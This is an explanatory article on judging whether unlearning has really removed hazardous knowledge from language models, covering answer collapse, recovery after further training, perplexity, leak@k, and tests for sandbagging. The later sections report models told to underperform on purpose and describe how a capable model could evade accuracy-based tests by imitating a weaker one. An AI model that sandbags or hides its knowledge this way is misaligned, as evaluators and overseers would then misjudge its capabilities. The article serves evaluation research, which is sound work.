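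Two similar methods might damage one model in the same way, so matches between different models are better evidence. SPUL, in the table, trains a short sequence of artificial tokens to place before the prompt. The adjacent columns come from small samples of questions.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | Adjacent biology | Adjacent security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
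| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient difference | 24.7% | 26.6% | 22.5% | 40.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, SPUL | 24.7% | 26.6% | 22.5% | 40.0% | 23.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 26.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, gradient difference | 24.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SPUL | 24.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 25.2% |

Models of different sizes from different developers are unlikely to agree on four sets of questions by guessing. The simplest explanation is that the first two models answered almost every question with one letter and the last three with another, and that the few exceptions account for the differences in the last column. The 40.0% in adjacent security would then be the share of that letter in a small answer key, even though it looks like retained knowledge. Only the models' predictions can confirm this.

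A normal general-knowledge score rules out a collapse to one answer on all questions, but the model may still collapse on hazardous ones. After unlearning with RMU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.7% on general knowledge and 25.9% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The model could have lost its cybersecurity knowledge, or it could be giving the same letter whenever a question resembles the documents used for unlearning. The evaluator therefore needs to see how often the model predicts each letter on the target questions.

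Scoring only the answer letters can also hide a model's tendency to decline. If unlearning makes a refusal the most likely reply, this scoring still records one of the four letters. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option lets the model decline within the test, and comparing how often the original and unlearned models choose it shows how much the four-option result depended on forced choice. The new option's letter should vary, because a model that always gives the last letter would otherwise appear to be declining. Even a model that chooses the option wherever it appears may have learned to decline while still being able to produce the answer.

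### Recovery after further training

If a little training restores a lost ability, the model probably hadn't lost all the knowledge behind it. Ataee and Triantafillou trained the unlearned models on 50 of the hazardous documents for five passes, then retested the models.

After unlearning with RMU, training on fifty documents raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on WMDP biology from 32.9% to 69.4%, within half a point of its original score. After unlearning with Adaptive-RMU, the same training raised it from 26.9% to 68.7%. Fifty documents are unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of varied questions, so most of the knowledge probably survived unlearning. Giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge would show how much a model learns from the documents.

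The models that had collapsed completely recovered much less. After gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.7% and 26.6% on the two parts of WMDP both before and after the extra training, while its general knowledge rose only from 26.8% to 28.7%. The extra training may have failed to repair the model, in which case its WMDP scores don't measure what it still stores. An evaluator who looked only at WMDP would miss this possibility and conclude that gradient ascent had removed the knowledge permanently, while RMU had only hidden it.

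A model can retain knowledge after its score collapses, as Zephyr-7B did. Gradient ascent lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 60.4% to 26.3%, which is near chance. Training on the hazardous documents then raised it to 54.5%. Those documents can't have taught the model the dozens of unrelated subjects in MMLU, so most of that knowledge had survived. Its average on WMDP also rose by 16.5 points, about 55% of what it had lost. Ataee and Triantafillou interpret this as a partial repair of the whole model, but the training still brought back hazardous knowledge that had seemed lost after the first test.

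Of the destroyed Zephyr models that were retrained, only the one damaged by gradient ascent recovered. The other two, including the one damaged by gradient difference, stayed near 25% on WMDP. Recovery is good evidence that knowledge survived, but a model that fails to recover may have lost the knowledge or may still be unable to express it. The same applies to calibration and other attempts to repair a damaged model's answers.

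### Likelihood and written answers

Measuring perplexity on general text helps to detect a destroyed model. Gradient ascent raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia about 600-fold, while RMU, Adaptive-RMU and DPO hardly changed it.

Likelihood on the hazardous text is much less useful. DPO raised perplexity there by a factor of about 10³¹, but the model still answered 64.1% of the biology questions correctly. The mismatch was even larger for Qwen3-32B. NPO, a method that trains directly against the hazardous documents, raised its perplexity on them by a factor of about 10⁴⁰, while its WMDP biology score rose from 81.5% to 83.0%. These methods train the model to give such documents a low probability. A high perplexity shows that this training succeeded, but the model can still use the same knowledge to answer questions in a different format.

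Having the model write its answer removes the help that multiple-choice options provide, but a single greedy answer can also fail to show what the model knows. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example from MUSE-News, a benchmark in which a model has to forget certain news articles. The question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the correct answer is 669. A model unlearned with NPO wrote unrelated text under greedy decoding, but when they sampled 64 answers, at least one contained 669.

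Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. If each answer is simply right or wrong, and c out of n sampled answers are right, the estimate for one question is

> leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k answers contains none of the right ones. Suppose 4 of 200 sampled answers reveal the forgotten fact. A single sample reveals it 2% of the time, but leak@64 is about 79%.

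The measure needs an answer that is hard to guess. With four options, random guessing gives the correct letter at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. Even written answers need a control, because a reference model retrained without the articles also produced 669 in one of its 64 answers, possibly by guessing a number close to 666. Evaluators should compare the unlearned model's leakage with that of a model that never saw the material.

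### Below-chance accuracy as evidence of knowledge

In capability testing, a model may score low because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows a test that psychologists use on people who may be faking memory loss. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right when each question has two options. On 100 such questions, a guesser gets 30 or fewer right about once in 25,000 tests. A person who scores that low has probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

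The size of the shortfall gives a rough estimate of this knowledge. Suppose a model recognises the correct answer to a fraction s of the questions and always avoids it, while guessing at random on the rest. With K options, its accuracy is

> accuracy = (1 − s) / K

so s is 1 − K × accuracy. An accuracy of 5% on ten-option questions would mean that the model recognised about half the answers.

A model can also score below chance without knowing the answers, by choosing the same option every time. Always answering A on the social-science part of MMLU scores 21.7%, about four standard deviations below chance. Evaluators have to shuffle the options, or compare the score with the lowest constant-answer baseline, before they take a below-chance score as a sign of knowledge.

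Cacioli gave three small models 500 questions in each of four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. One prompt told the models to deliberately underperform and act like a much weaker model. Another prompt, used on about 167 questions per subject, told them to choose the option they thought least likely to be correct. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four subjects. Random guessing would score 10%.

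| Model | Normal prompt | Told to underperform | Told to choose the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.4% | 43.5% | 5.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42.0% | 39.5% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.2% | 26.0% | 21.2% |

When the prompt asked for underperformance, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was Llama's 15.6% in law. Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow that instruction, but they fell well below chance when the prompt told them exactly how to choose, averaging 5.7% and 5.0%. Those averages are too low to be luck. Some of the results for individual subjects could be luck because each subject had so few questions, and Qwen's 12.0% in law was slightly above chance.

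The formula gives an s of about 43% for Qwen, close to the 39% estimated from its normal score after correcting for guessing. For Phi, the two figures are 51% and 36%. The formula may give a higher estimate for Phi because a model with only partial knowledge can still recognize that the correct option isn't the least likely one. So a below-chance score can be evidence of knowledge, but we can conclude little from the absence of such a score, because a model can underperform without avoiding the correct answers.

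### How Llama-3-8B underperformed

Llama followed the instruction to do badly, mostly by favouring letters near the middle of the list. It answered E on 31.8% of the questions and F on 26.1%, and the normalised entropy of its predictions fell from 0.977 to 0.793.

Its accuracy then depended heavily on which letter was correct. The instruction to underperform raised accuracy by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions whose correct answer was E, and lowered it by 22.7 points on those whose correct answer was A. An evaluator might see no underperformance if E was the correct answer to many of the test's questions.

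The options had been in the same order throughout, so the model could have chosen E and F because of something in their texts. *Option-Order Randomisation* tested this by asking the same 2,000 questions again, both in the original order and with the options rotated. In the original order, the instruction lowered Llama's accuracy from 38.0% to 21.7% and its normalised entropy from 0.972 to 0.681.

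*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* specified in advance that the model would count as following the letter if it gave the same letter in both option orders on more than half the questions. The model did so on 37.3% of questions, followed the option text to its new letter on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%, so the planned test was inconclusive.

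Rotating the options hardly changed the overall distribution of chosen letters. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after rotation, although every option text had changed places. The total variation distance between the two distributions was 0.025, compared with 0.481 between the normal and underperforming models. The preference was therefore for the letter or its position, even though the model didn't answer every question with the same letter.

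Llama's answers still depended on the content of the questions. After rotation, it chose E for about half of all questions, but for 72.1% of those where E was correct. A model that ignored the questions would have chosen E at the same rate whether or not it was correct. Accuracy was only 4.3% when A was correct, but this is weak evidence that Llama avoided A, because it chose E, F or G about 80% of the time and each of the other seven letters less than 3% of the time on average.

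### Separating intent from damage

Llama-3-8B under this instruction resembles the 4-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B, which rounding had damaged. Each strongly favoured one letter but still had information about the correct answers. A collapse onto a few letters can therefore be a sign that a score is unreliable, but it can't show whether an instruction or damage caused the collapse.

The other measures help narrow down the cause. The table shows what to expect when a model scores near chance on one hazardous topic.

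| Possible cause | General knowledge | Adjacent topics | Likelihood of general text | Written answers on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective loss of knowledge | Normal | Nearly normal | Normal | Wrong, even in many samples |
| Knowledge hidden by unlearning | Normal | Often lower | Normal | Sometimes correct, especially after further training |
| General damage | Near the floor | Near the floor | Much lower | Broken, or the same for every question |
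| Underperformance on this topic | Normal | Normal or lower | Normal | Wrong, but correct under another prompt |

Measuring general knowledge and likelihood mainly helps identify general damage. The other three causes can produce similar results on both measures, so the evaluator has to try to draw out the knowledge with other prompts, repeated sampling or further training. A wrong written answer doesn't show which cause is responsible, because a model that underperforms on multiple choice can also write wrong answers.

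In Cacioli's experiments, the evaluator could restore Llama's normal score by removing the instruction, but in a real capability test the evaluator may not know what triggers the underperformance. *Option-Order Randomisation* describes how Tice and colleagues (2024) added random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally lowers a score, but it can raise the score of a sandbagging model by disrupting the underperformance more than the model's ability. A clear rise would be hard to explain if the model lacked the ability.

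The letter test has had only a narrow trial. Of three small models explicitly told to do badly, only Llama complied. Nobody yet knows how often other unusual prompts would lower the entropy of a model that isn't underperforming.

A more capable model might not leave this trace. It could answer 20% of the questions correctly and spread its wrong answers evenly over the letters, so its prediction table would look like a weaker model's. In an auditing exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025), which the follow-up study also describes, sandbagging models defeated accuracy-based tests by imitating weaker models in much this way.
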